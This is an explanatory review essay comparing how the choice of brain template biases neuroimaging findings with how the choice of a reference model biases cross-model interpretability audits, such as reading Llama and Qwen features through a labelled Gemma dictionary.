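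They also checked whether the choice of template affected recordings of brain activity. Neighbouring points tended to have more similar activity over time after registration to the Indian templates than after registration to MNI152, which suggests slightly better alignment. The differences were small, and the pattern was reversed in some regions in the middle and back of the brain.

Lee and colleagues compared ancestries within one age group. Older Korean brains had needed less warping to fit their earlier template, made from 96 older Koreans, than to fit MNI152, but they acknowledge that this comparison mixed age with ancestry. Their new template, KNE200, comes from 100 men and 100 women aged 60 or over with normal cognition. They registered scans of 100 other older Koreans to KNE200 and to templates made from 434 older Caucasians, in matching age bands.

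In people aged 60 to 64, the right hippocampus moved an average of 1.3 mm when matched to the Korean template and 4.0 mm when matched to the Caucasian one. In the left hippocampus, the average absolute log-Jacobian was 0.05 with the Korean template and 0.17 with the Caucasian one, equivalent to expansions of about 5 and 19 per cent. The number of people in the template had a smaller effect. In the regions that Lee and colleagues highlight, KNE200 reduced displacement by 22 to 36 per cent compared with the 96-person Korean template, and by 58 to 78 per cent compared with the Caucasian templates.

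The displacement figures may exaggerate the effect of ancestry. In the same age group, one part of the right cerebellum moved 4.8 mm when scans were aligned to the Caucasian template, with a standard deviation of only 0.45 mm. A shift so similar in everyone could come partly from a fixed offset between the two templates' positions, which would have nothing to do with brain shape. An offset cannot change volumes, so the log-Jacobian results are stronger evidence. The Caucasian templates may also include people in the early stages of dementia, so ancestry may not be the only difference between the groups.

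The Korean template's advantage was also smaller in the oldest people. The template significantly reduced displacement in 115 of 133 regions at ages 60 to 64, but in only 80 regions at age 80 and over. In two regions, it caused more volume change in the oldest group than the Caucasian template did. Lee and colleagues suggest that rapid tissue loss in very old age may reduce the differences between populations.

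### Chinese and American children

Dong, Castellanos and colleagues (2020), in *Charting brain growth in tandem with brain templates at school age*, compared the effects of age and population in a single experiment. They built templates for ages 6 to 17, mostly at one-year intervals, from 674 Chinese and 190 American scans. They then registered scans of 84 other Chinese children, aged 7 to 12, to every template and scored each registration based on the amount of warping.

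| Template | Extra cost compared with a Chinese template of the right age |
|---|---|
| Chinese, wrong age | 0.39 |
| American, right age | 1.20 |
| American, wrong age | 1.50 |

On average, using a template for the wrong population worsened results about three times as much as using one for the wrong age. The test scans came from two sites that had not contributed to either set of templates, so a shared scanner is unlikely to explain the result.

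Size probably explains part of why a template from another population fits worse. When the team enlarged the Chinese templates to the size of MNI152, the enlarged templates still had the right shape but fitted Chinese children worse than the American templates did.

The number of scans is another possible cause. The Chinese template for nine-year-olds used 73 scans and the American one used 13, and small templates tend to need more warping. Registering American children to both sets would have helped separate the effects, because if the American templates were simply noisier, American children might have fitted them poorly too.

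### Brains changed by dementia

Frontotemporal dementia shrinks the frontal and temporal lobes, at the front and sides of the brain, so patients' brains can look very different from MNI152. In *MNI-FTD templates, unbiased average templates of frontotemporal dementia variants*, Dadar, Manera and colleagues (2021) made a template for each of three variants of the disease and another from healthy people of similar age. They registered everyone's scans to a newer version of MNI152 and to the template for their own group, then inspected the results for visible failures.

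| Group | People | Failures with MNI152 | Failures with own group's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 133 | 4 | 1 |
| Behavioural variant | 70 | 4 | 0 |
| Semantic variant | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Nonfluent variant | 30 | 3 | 0 |

Registration to MNI152 failed for 3 per cent of the healthy group and about 7 per cent of the patients. Age may therefore account for some failures and disease for others, but the numbers are too small to be sure. A visible failure is stronger evidence than a large displacement because the alignment is plainly wrong.

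A weakness of the test is that the same scans had also been used to make the matched templates. Dadar and colleagues partly addressed this by making new templates from 30 randomly chosen people per group. The failure rates were similar, even though about 100 of the healthy people were not included in the new template for their group. This also suggests that the number of people in each template did not cause the result.

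### A very small advantage for a Saudi template

Althobaiti, Moria and colleagues (2025), in *Construction of a Structurally Unbiased Brain Template with High Image Quality*, built what they believe is the first Saudi brain template, using scans of seven women aged 25 to 30. After removing overall differences in size, they registered scans of four other Saudi women to this template and to three existing ones. For each scan, they averaged the signed log-Jacobian, so most expansion and compression cancelled out.

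| Template | Median log-Jacobian | Equivalent average shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi | −0.02368 | 2.34% |
| Indian (IBA100) | −0.02413 | 2.38% |
| Chinese (CN200) | −0.02513 | 2.48% |
| Caucasian (US200) | −0.02557 | 2.52% |

Althobaiti and colleagues conclude that the Saudi template preserves volumes best and that population-specific templates are therefore important. The gap between the Saudi and Caucasian templates is less than 0.2 percentage points. In a structure of 3,000 cubic millimetres, this would be about 6 cubic millimetres, or six of the study's voxels. The gap between the Saudi and Indian templates would be about one voxel.

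A gap this small is unlikely to matter in practice, and it may be due to chance. If all four templates fitted equally well, the Saudi one would still come first one time in four. Althobaiti and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few scans for meaningful statistical comparisons. The study also does not show that the templates are interchangeable. Averaging signed values could hide larger local differences, because positive and negative values cancel out, and a template made from seven people is probably at a disadvantage against templates made from many more.

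### Overlap between populations

All these studies compare group averages, but individuals vary widely within each group, so the groups can overlap. In Lee and colleagues' KNE200 data, for example, men's brains had an average length of 165.0 mm and women's 158.4 mm, with standard deviations of about 8 mm. If lengths follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would have a longer brain than a randomly chosen man about 28 per cent of the time.

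Populations overlap in the same way, so a matched template can be significantly better on average and still be the worse choice for some people. Labels such as "Indian" also cover a lot of variation. Holla and colleagues point out that India has more than 1.3 billion people with diverse ancestries, and that even closely related people can have different numbers of grooves in the same part of the brain. They also stress that the differences between templates are anatomical and have no bearing on behaviour or intelligence. A model family's name may likewise be only a rough guide to which reference model will fit.

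### Less warping and more accurate results

Displacement and the log-Jacobian measure how much a registration changes a scan, not whether the result is correct. If the software left every scan untouched, displacement would be zero and nothing would be aligned. A blurry template might need less warping because it has less detail to match. But a brain that moves 4 mm can still receive the right labels once the software reverses the warp. In interpretability, the fraction of variance explained has a similar limitation.

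Large distortions could nevertheless affect a medical study. Lee and colleagues calculate that registration enlarged the parahippocampal gyrus, a region next to the hippocampus, by 247 cubic millimetres with their 96-person template and by 33 with KNE200. By their figures, the same region is about 200 cubic millimetres smaller in people with mild cognitive impairment than in healthy people, so they warn that the choice of template could confound a comparison of the two groups. This would happen only if registration enlarged the region more in one group than in the other, because an equal enlargement would largely cancel out in the difference between their averages.

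## When the choice of brain template changes a study's findings

A template can stretch every brain in a study without changing the conclusion. To check whether the template affects the findings, researchers repeat the analysis on the same scans and change only the template. Any difference in the findings then comes from the template, but researchers can't tell from this which finding is correct. For that, they need scans for which they already know the answer, such as two scans of the same person taken minutes apart.

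### Brain activity in children and older adults

For *Reducing Individual Variation for fMRI Studies in Children* (2015), Weng, Dong and colleagues scanned 29 Chinese children, about eight years old, with functional MRI (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Sixteen had spent a year learning to calculate by picturing an abacus, and 13 had not. In the scanner, the children saw two pictures of abacus beads in quick succession and pressed a button to show whether the pictures matched.

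The team analysed the scans with the adult MNI template, a template made from 53 Chinese children, and an average of the 29 participants. The trained and untrained groups differed in the same five regions with all three. The trained group also showed more activity in the right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye socket, but this difference was significant only with the two children's templates.

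The MNI template probably weakened this result without removing it. In the trained group alone, the orbitofrontal activity was significant with every template. Weng and colleagues gave each child a score for how much the linear part of registration had scaled and skewed the brain. Trained children with higher scores tended to show weaker orbitofrontal activity. After the team adjusted for the score, the group difference became significant with the MNI template too.

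The same adjustment also produced a new difference in the left orbitofrontal cortex, but only with the template from 53 children. Weng and colleagues interpret the extra findings as a sign of greater sensitivity. They may be right, but nobody knows which regions truly differ between the groups, and with so few children, a small change in the analysis can change whether a result is significant.

The template hardly mattered in a simpler task. In *Using Large-Scale Statistical Chinese Brain Template (Chinese2020) in Popular Neuroimage Analysis Toolkits*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2017) asked 22 healthy older adults to tap a finger every few seconds. They analysed the scans in SPM, first with its default Western template and then with Chinese2020. The same nine regions were active in both analyses.

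The borders of those regions did change. Outside the cerebellum, an average of 69 per cent of each region lay in grey matter with Chinese2020, compared with 51 per cent with the default template. The activity should come from grey matter, so the higher figure is some evidence that Chinese2020 placed it more accurately, though the figure may also depend on how much grey matter each template contains. A researcher who only wanted to know which regions respond to finger tapping would have reached the same answer with either template.

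### Football players before and during a season

In *Development of brain atlases for early-to-middle adolescent collision-sport athletes*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied 64 male American football players aged 14 to 18, none of whom was diagnosed with a concussion during the study. They used diffusion imaging, which measures how water moves through tissue, to compare the players' brains before the season and in its second half. Anisotropy is the degree to which water moves in one main direction, as it does along nerve fibres, and axial diffusivity is how freely it moves in that direction.

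The team used two standard templates, FMRIB58 and IITv3.0, and built two more from the players' own scans, one with the software package ANTs and one with DTI-TK. The analysis covered about 30,000 voxels along the centres of the white matter tracts.

| Template | Voxels with lower anisotropy | Part of these in the fornix (mm³) | Voxels with lower axial diffusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMRIB58 | 16,885 | 14 | 888 |
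| IITv3.0 | 16,040 | 5 | 0 |
| Players' scans, ANTs | 16,785 | 99 | 571 |
| Players' scans, DTI-TK | 15,864 | 13 | 100 |

With every template, anisotropy fell in 53 to 56 per cent of the voxels, so the overall finding is stable. Results for the fornix, a small tract surrounded by fluid, varied twentyfold between templates. The fall in axial diffusivity disappeared with the IITv3.0 template.

Zou and colleagues conclude that their ANTs template is more sensitive to regional differences. This holds for the fornix, but the largest result for axial diffusivity came from FMRIB58, which represents healthy adults. Results from the two templates made from the players also differed, by a factor of more than five for axial diffusivity. How a team builds a template can therefore matter as much as whose brains it uses.

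Both standard templates showed few affected voxels in the fornix, FMRIB58 because most of the fornix appeared unchanged and IITv3.0 because the analysis included hardly any of it. Zou and colleagues report that the affected voxels made up 61 per cent of the fornix with the ANTs template, 9 per cent with FMRIB58 and 62 per cent with IITv3.0. These percentages imply that the analysis included roughly 160 fornix voxels with ANTs or FMRIB58, but only about eight with IITv3.0.

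None of the four results is known to be correct. Other researchers have reported both rises and falls in fornix anisotropy among young athletes in collision sports.

### Autism and brain volume

In *Inter-Method Discrepancies in Brain Volume Estimation May Drive Inconsistent Findings in Autism*, Katuwal, Baum and colleagues (2016) used three standard software packages to compare scans of 417 autistic people and 459 others. SPM measured 1.5 per cent more grey matter in the autistic group, a significant difference. FreeSurfer showed almost no difference, and FSL measured 0.2 per cent less, which was not significant.

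A result can be significant with one package and narrowly miss significance with another without any real disagreement between them, so Katuwal and colleagues also tested the disagreement directly. SPM's estimates of grey matter were on average 106 millilitres higher than FSL's. After adjustment for age, sex and scanning site, this gap was about 12 millilitres larger in autistic people, so it did not cancel out when the team compared the two groups. With the same adjustments, the group difference in SPM's estimates was 13.7 millilitres, so nearly all of it depends on which package is used.

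To see which package was most accurate, an operator traced the space inside the skull by hand on scans of 25 people. SPM's estimate came closest, at about 2 per cent too high, while FSL's was about 16 per cent too low. This doesn't settle the question about autism. The team chose the 25 people the packages disagreed about most, and an accurate total for the space inside the skull does not guarantee an equally accurate measure of grey matter in both groups.

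The template is only one possible cause. SPM and FreeSurfer use different templates, but they also use different algorithms, and FSL separates grey matter from other tissue without a template. The study is good evidence that processing choices can create or remove a finding, but it cannot show how much the template contributed.

### Shrinkage in brains that had not changed

The clearest example of a false finding comes from studies that use an earlier scan of the same person as the reference. Dementia researchers often measure how fast the hippocampus shrinks. They can outline it in a person's first scan, register a later scan to the first, and calculate the change in volume from the warp. Differences in ancestry or sex cannot cause a mismatch here, but Yushkevich, Avants and colleagues showed in *Bias in estimation of hippocampal atrophy using deformation-based morphometry* (2010) that the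 method can still measure shrinkage where there is none.

The head is never in quite the same position in two scans, so the software keeps the first scan fixed and rotates the later one to line up with it. After the rotation, the points of the image grid fall between the original voxels, and the software estimates each new value as a weighted average of its neighbours. This interpolation blurs edges. Suppose a row of voxels across the border of the hippocampus has brightness values of 0, 0, 100 and 100. A shift of half a voxel turns them into 0, 50 and 100. The later scan now has a softer edge than the first. When the software computes the local warp that best matches the two images, it can treat this difference in sharpness as a movement of the border.

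Yushkevich and colleagues measured the effect with data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a large North American study that takes two structural scans of each participant in every session. They randomly labelled one scan of each pair "baseline" and the other "followup". The hippocampus doesn't shrink measurably within a session, so the average change should have been zero.

| Scan that the software moved and interpolated | Apparent shrinkage |
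|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 3.12% |
| Baseline only | −3.30% (growth) |
| Both, by half the distance each | 0.08% |

The change of sign is strong evidence that the processing caused the error, because the brains and scans were the same in each row. Some researchers rotate and warp scans with separate programs. This interpolates the follow-up scan twice, which raised the false shrinkage to 5.15 per cent. A second registration method produced false shrinkage of 1.41 per cent when it moved only the follow-up scan.

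The team also found a way to detect the error without same-day scans. If the hippocampus shrinks at a steady rate, a line through the shrinkage measured at 6 and 12 months should pass through zero at the start of the study. For 80 people with mild cognitive impairment, the line started at 0.5 per cent, not significantly different from zero, when the software moved both scans equally. It started at 3.8 per cent when the software moved only the later scan, as if the hippocampus had already shrunk that much on the first day.

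Processing two scans differently can create false changes even without blurring, as Reuter, Schmansky and colleagues found in *Within-subject template estimation for unbiased longitudinal image analysis* (2012). They used pairs of scans taken about 12 minutes apart from 115 healthy people, and did not rotate or interpolate either scan. They used the finished labels from one scan as the starting point for labelling the other. Several structures appeared to change in volume, probably because the software could refine the labels further on the other scan. The error disappeared when the team treated both scans identically.

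The review *Methodological considerations in longitudinal morphometry of traumatic brain injury* notes that bias can arise when researchers do not treat data from different times equivalently. People who outline structures by hand can work without knowing which scan came first, but this is harder when software compares the scans directly. *USLR* (Casamitjana, Sala-Llonch and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool for unbiased registration of repeated scans.

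In the football study, Zou and colleagues built their templates from preseason scans only, then used them to compare preseason scans with later ones. The preseason scans may have fitted the templates slightly better for that reason alone. This difference in fit cannot explain the overall fall in anisotropy, which was just as widespread with FMRIB58, but it might have contributed to the fornix result. Interpretability researchers could face the same problem if they train a dictionary on a model and then use it to look for changes after further training. The dictionary would probably reconstruct the original model better, and some of the apparent change could come from its poorer fit to the later version.

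### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A large error does not always change a conclusion. Yushkevich and colleagues also measured shrinkage over 12 months in the people with mild cognitive impairment and in 57 healthy people.

| Scan that the software moved | Impaired group | Healthy group | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 5.80% | 4.42% | 1.38 |
| Both equally | 2.04% | 0.69% | 1.35 |

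The false shrinkage raised both rates by similar amounts, so the difference between the groups barely changed. A researcher asking whether the hippocampus shrinks faster in impaired people would have reached the right answer with either method.

An inflated estimate of brain shrinkage can mislead someone planning a drug trial. A drug that slows shrinkage by a quarter would reduce the true rate by about 0.5 percentage points, but a planner using the inflated rate would expect a reduction of 1.45 points. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect relative to the variation between people. The trial would therefore recruit only about a ninth of the people it needed. Reuter and colleagues cite Thompson and Holland (2011) and Yushkevich and colleagues for the warning that this kind of bias can make trials far too small.

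Reuter and colleagues doubt that the error usually cancels. They argue that it is unlikely to affect two groups equally when one group's brains hardly change and the other's degenerate. In the data from Yushkevich and colleagues, the error did not differ significantly between the groups, but their tests could detect only an error that adds a fixed amount. If software instead recorded four-fifths of any real shrinkage, two scans from the same session would still show no change, and the line through later measurements would still start at zero. But a true difference of 1.35 percentage points between groups would appear as 1.08.

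There is some evidence for an error of this kind. In a simulation described by Yushkevich and colleagues, Camara and colleagues (2008) tested registration methods on synthetic brain images with known amounts of shrinkage. The methods significantly underestimated shrinkage in the pattern of Alzheimer's disease, but not in the pattern of healthy ageing. Such an error would make patients and healthy people look more alike than they are.

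### When a common template was good enough

Reuter and colleagues also tested whether FreeSurfer could detect a change of known size, by editing copies of 14 healthy people's scans to make the left hippocampus about 2 per cent smaller. The software processed each original and copy independently, using its standard atlas, and recovered the reduction without detectable bias. The measurements varied more than when it shared information between the two scans. Real disease changes the brain in more complicated ways, but the result suggests that a common reference can be adequate for measuring a small change in a healthy brain.

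The evidence for diffusion imaging is mixed. Zou and colleagues cite Van Hecke and colleagues (2011), who found in simulated and real data that a template made from the study population detected changes with higher sensitivity and specificity than a standard one. They also cite two evaluations in healthy adults in which the standard IIT template outperformed population-specific templates. Scan quality may explain part of the disagreement, since a template built from poor scans can align brains less accurately than a good standard one.

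A common template therefore seems safest when the effect is strong and covers a large area, as in finger tapping or the overall fall in anisotropy. It is riskier for a small structure such as the fornix, or for a weak effect in a region that is hard to register, such as the orbitofrontal cortex.

Measuring how much each template warped the scans would not have revealed these differences. Compared with the ANTs template, FMRIB58 caused significantly more distortion in about 588,000 voxels of the players' preseason scans, and IITv3.0 did in about 598,000. The two standard templates were almost equally poor by that measure, yet axial diffusivity fell in 888 voxels with one and in none with the other.

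Interpretability researchers could borrow both kinds of test. They could repeat an audit with a different reference model to see which findings change. They could also compare a model with an exact copy, sending only one of them through the mapping, so that any difference they found would come from the mapping itself. In a harder version, they would train a known change into the copy and check whether the audit found it and measured its size correctly.

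## Experiments that read several models through one labelled model

Puri and colleagues used the labels of one Gemma dictionary to find and steer concepts in models from four other families. This worked well for everyday concepts such as chess and gardening. But most of their tests began with concepts that Gemma had, so they provide little evidence about concepts it lacks. Other teams have moved dictionaries or behavioural directions between models. In three cases they also changed the reference, which tests for bias more directly.

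### From a Gemma label to a Llama feature

The atlas came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The subjects, all transformers, were GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral 8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The team took a million short passages from the Pile, a public text collection, and used half to fit the mappings and half to test them.

For each passage, the team kept only each feature's highest value on any token. This preserves brief responses. If a feature has the value 9 on one token of a 30-token passage and 0 on the rest, its highest value is 9 but its average is 0.3. Switching to averages made orthogonal Procrustes, the team's best mapping method, less accurate in all three models they checked.

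To search a subject model, an auditor writes a concept query, a list q with one weight for each atlas feature. For "dogs and cats", Puri and colleagues gave four Gemma features a weight of 1 and all the others 0. An auditor can also let software pick the features whose labels best match a typed request, or run example texts through Gemma and average the atlas activations. The mapping then turns the query into a score for every subject feature:

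s = T̂q / ‖q‖

Here T̂ is the mapping T with each row divided by its length, so each score is the cosine similarity between a subject feature's row and the query. If a row has a weight of 0.6 on "cats" and 0.8 on "dogs", the feature scores 0.6 for a query about cats and 0.99 for one about both.

A query about secrets and deception found two relevant features in layer 12 of the base Llama model. The chess feature, number 13419, matched features that respond to chess writing in all three Llama versions. Some matches were looser, such as the one between the Gemma label "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences" and a Llama feature whose sample passage describes someone dozing off on a plane. An auditor who copied that label to the Llama feature might describe a sleep feature as a dream feature.

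### Tests that start from Gemma's features

To test the mapping, the team picked 100 atlas features at random. They noted which test passages activated each feature in Gemma, translated the feature into the subject model, and ranked the passages by how well the subject's activations matched the translated feature. They scored each ranking by average precision. To compute it, they took each passage that activated the feature in Gemma, found what share of the passages ranked at or above it did so, and averaged these shares. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.046 for a random one.

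With Procrustes, average precision ranged from 0.36 for GPT-2 to 0.49 for Ministral and for layer 19 of Llama. These scores are far above chance, but the families can't be clearly ranked, because the layers of the instruction-tuned Llama alone ranged from 0.38 to 0.49. The subjects also didn't include a second Gemma model, so there is no same-family score to show how much of the shortfall comes from the change of family.

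The measure also treats Gemma's feature as correct. If Llama's chess feature also responded to chess slang that Gemma's feature misses, the passages with that slang would count as errors. A low score can therefore mean that the subject model represents a concept differently, or more accurately.

For steering, the team added a multiple of s to the subject's activations and rescaled the result to its original length. They used ten concepts, each built from between four and 34 Gemma features. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. The "faithfulness" score is

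f = 100 × (r − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

where r₀ is the share of continuations that express the concept without steering and r is the share with steering, at whichever strength works best. If steering raises the share from 10 to 55 per cent, f is 50.

| Subject model | Where the team steered | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | One layer | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | One layer | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | One layer (five tried separately) | 27 to 55 |
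| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Five layers at once | 85 |

Random directions scored between 1 and 8, so Gemma's features clearly carried information about the concepts. The team steered GPT-2 at only one layer, so the score of 85 does not show that Llama suits the atlas better than GPT-2 does. The score also does not show that the text still made sense, because the instructions to GPT-4o mini included an example in which "Paris, Texas, USA" followed by a string of years counts as clearly expressing the concept of Paris.

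As a second measure, the team ran the steered text through Gemma and checked whether the atlas features in the query became more active. This tests the transfer with the same Gemma features it started from, so the score would rise even if Llama's steered text activated a feature for the wrong reason. The ratings from GPT-4o mini are better evidence because they do not depend on Gemma.

The most useful comparison is with steering that needs no reference. The team generated between 136 and 171 example texts for each concept and used them to compute one steering direction inside Llama and another in the atlas, which they then translated for use in Llama. Averaged over five layers, Llama's own directions scored 37.8 and the translated ones 32.2. The translated directions scored 14 points lower at layer 19 but slightly higher at layer 3. The average gap is modest, but the concepts were things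 like cars, gardening and video games, which most language models probably represent in similar ways.

### A test that starts from Llama's features

The retrieval test addresses an auditor's worry more directly because it starts with features of the subject model. The team took features from layer 19 of the instruction-tuned Llama, using descriptions that other researchers had already generated. GPT-4o mini wrote 20 texts to fit each description. The team ran the texts through Gemma, averaged the atlas activations to form a query, and checked how highly the original Llama feature ranked.

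A feature scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on. The average score was 0.97 with both the 16,384-feature atlas and one about four times as large.

This result covers only 454 features, about 3 per cent of the layer. Puri and colleagues kept a feature only if its description was reliable and the generated texts activated it strongly enough in Llama. These checks are sensible, but they remove features that are hard to put into words, which may include those an auditor has never seen before. The ranking task was probably easy too, because it seems to have included only these 454 features. The reported chance score is 0.015, which matches random ranking among 454 features, whereas random ranking across the whole layer would score below 0.001.

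Retrieval can also succeed when Gemma lacks the concept. Suppose a Llama feature responds to signs that a text is a test, and Gemma has no such feature. The 20 generated texts might still activate Gemma features for multiple-choice questions and formal instructions. That combination could be distinctive enough to rank the right Llama feature first, even though no Gemma label describes what the feature responds to. A high score shows that the texts can be distinguished by their Gemma activations, but an auditor also needs the labels to describe the concept.

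For search, these results support Puri and colleagues' case for building one good atlas. An auditor can narrow thousands of features to a short list and check the top ones directly in the subject model. The case is much weaker when a search finds nothing, because the concept may be missing from the subject model, the atlas or the shared texts. The team varied the atlas's size but not its model family, so the experiments can't show whether a Llama or Qwen atlas would have found different things.

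### Losses within one family

Some loss occurs even when both models come from the same developer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved dictionaries from small models to larger ones in the same family. They fitted two linear maps with offsets, one from the large model's activations y down to the small model's, Py + p, and one back up, Ux + u. Putting the small model's SAE between them gives

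f = σ(EPy + Ep + b)

ŷ = UDf + Uc + u

This is also an SAE, but for the large model, with UD as its dictionary. Each feature keeps its number and label but gets a new direction.

| Small model to large model | Variance unexplained in the small model | Variance unexplained after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-2 Small to Medium | 11% | 39% |
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% |

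Part of the loss is unavoidable because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations per layer and the 9B model has 3,584, so the transferred features leave at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions uncovered. Cross-family studies need a baseline of this kind. Without one, researchers may mistake losses that would have happened anyway for effects of the change of family.

Chen and colleagues also moved steering directions that make a model answer in a particular language. The table gives the percentage of answers in that language.

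| Language | 2B direction used in 2B | 2B direction moved to 9B | 9B's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 83 | 85 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 |
| Swedish | 69 | 31 | 79 |
| Greek | 85 | 4 | 87 |
| Czech | 42 | 0 | 55 |

Both models have a direction for Greek that works, but the map between them almost completely loses it. The likely cause is the text the team used to fit the map, a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. Languages that are rarer in it tended to transfer worse. An auditor who relied on the map could wrongly conclude that the larger model has no Greek direction. A transferred direction can also work better than the model's own. For French, the 9B model's own direction worked 9 per cent of the time and the transferred one 69 per cent.

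The losses also depend on the kind of feature. The team had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the grammar. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version, and semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Auditors care mostly about semantic features, so an average over all features may make them overconfident.

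### Families that transfer badly

Puri and colleagues chose Gemma as their reference family, but it matches other families poorly in two other studies. Kim and Han use anchor texts for their coordinates, but take the behavioural directions from labelled examples in the source models. They held out each of five families in turn and tested whether a classifier trained on the other four could identify which of ten behaviours or topics a prompt involved. Accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.86 for Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.16 for Gemma, compared with 0.10 for random guessing.

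Directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among the other four families, but 0.19 between those families and Gemma. The mismatch varied by topic. Gemma's similarity to the others was about 0.62 for mathematics but slightly negative for factual questions and scientific reasoning, meaning that its directions there pointed weakly the opposite way.

These figures may reflect the method as much as Gemma itself. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families. When they read every model at five-eighths of its depth, Gemma's layer stayed the same, but the average accuracy over the five families rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.18. Since Gemma accounts for most of that spread, its accuracy probably rose to around 0.4. The classifier may also have learned to recognise datasets, because the examples of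 each behaviour come from a single benchmark.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used several models to define the space. They trained a shared set of 3,072 coordinates on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B. Each model has its own linear encoder into the space and decoder out of it. They trained the encoders to place the same text in the same position, and the decoders to recover the original activations. They then froze everything and added OLMo 2 7B by training only a new encoder and decoder, with the average position of the four original models as the target.

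The team first screened nine candidate models by fitting a linear map between each one and Llama 3.2 3B. For each of 4,096 new passages, they checked whether the mapped activations were closest to those for the same passage. Four candidates succeeded at least 98.6 per cent of the time. The other five, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini, Yi 1.5 6B and Apertus 8B, succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and the team left them out. The interface's later results are good, but they apply only to models that passed this test.

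Mistral was in the well-matched group in Kim and Han's study but failed here, so a model's family alone does not predict whether it will fit. Among the models that passed, width (the number of activations per layer) mattered more than family. Encoding and decoding preserved 73 per cent of the variance in both OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, although only Llama's family had helped to define the space. Both models have a width of 4,096, which the interface must compress to 3,072.

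A model that fails a linear match may still contain the information. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a more flexible method, in which a trained adapter converts one model's activations into input for Qwen3 4B, which then answers questions about the original text. Qwen's answers scored 0.369 for similarity to the correct ones when the activations came from Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.354 when they came from Gemma 3 4B, one of the models that failed the linear screen. The best score, 0.377, came from a larger Yi model. But the adapter is first trained to reconstruct the input text, so it can succeed even if the two models represent concepts differently.

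### Changing the reference

The screening test is one of the few experiments repeated with another reference. When Kim and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen, the same models passed and failed. Variance explained depended more on the reference, and a fixed cut-off on that measure would have misclassified two models that later joined successfully.

This is only partly reassuring, because Llama and Qwen match each other closely. Replacing one with the other is like replacing one brain template with another made from the same population. A harder test would be to use Gemma or Mistral as the reference and check whether any of the rejected models then pass.

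Kim and Han did include a reference that fits badly. They took behavioural directions from one source family at a time and tested them on Mistral.

| Source family | Accuracy, choosing among ten behaviours | AUROC, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Phi | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 0.47 | 0.92 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The choice of source family barely affected results on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is toxic, but it mattered a great deal when the classifier had to choose among ten behaviours. An auditor with one narrow question may therefore be able to rely on a reference that would mislead someone surveying a model more generally.

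The quality of the reference may matter as well as its family. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) compares the word vectors of a small French-only model with those of two English models. After a rotation, the nearest English word was the correct translation 69 per cent of the time with GPT-2, but only 25 per cent with a model that had failed to learn English grammar, even though that model had the same architecture as the French one. With only two references, this evidence is only suggestive.

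All three comparisons concern activations, behavioural directions or word vectors. None tests whether an auditor would reach the same conclusions if the labelled dictionary were replaced with one from another model family.

### Local failures behind a good fit

Kim and colleagues also tested a tool, trained for Qwen2.5 7B, that describes activations in ordinary sentences. They translated other models' activations into Qwen2.5's, used the tool to describe them, and then used a simple text classifier to identify from the descriptions which of nine behaviours or topics the original text involved. Accuracy was 95 per cent for Qwen2.5's own activations, 88 to 94 per cent for the four models that defined the space, and 85 per cent for OLMo.

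Nearly all of OLMo's shortfall came from sentiment. The classifier recognised only three of its 50 sentiment examples (6 per cent), compared with at least 86 per cent for each of the other eight topics. Yet OLMo had the best measure of fit of all the translated models, meaning that the team could reconstruct Qwen's activations most accurately from its descriptions. A separate classifier working directly in the shared space detected OLMo's sentiment well, with an AUROC of 0.97, so the information was lost in the translation to Qwen or in the wording.

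The team also trained one dictionary on the shared space. Given the same text, two models typically had about 24 of their 32 active features in common. Replacing a model's activations with the shared dictionary's reconstruction raised its prediction error two to six times as much as using a dictionary trained for that model alone. Both increases were small compared with the effect of deleting the activations, so the shared dictionary captures most of the information the models use for prediction, but it is noticeably less precise than a dictionary trained for one model.

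In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), linear maps between the middle layers of two models fitted their training data almost perfectly, but the text they produced contained no correct answers. The test passed the mapped activations through the target model's output layer, which normally receives activations from the final layer, and this may explain part of the failure. The result is still another reason to check a mapping on the task an auditor cares about.

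The reading model can also contribute its own content. When Kim and colleagues inserted a translated Llama activation into the upper layers of Qwen and had Qwen complete a sentence about which AI model it was, Qwen answered that it was Qwen. This is expected, because they replaced only the last token's activation and the rest of the context was Qwen's. But it shows how an answer about the reading model can look like an answer about the model being studied.

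### The model that writes the labels

The language model that writes an atlas's labels is a second, less visible reference, because it describes features in its own terms. Suppose a Gemma feature responds to texts written to test AI models, but the labelling model calls it "formal instructions". Searching the labels for signs of testing would miss this feature in every subject model. Replacing Gemma with Llama might not expose the mistake if the same model labelled both dictionaries.

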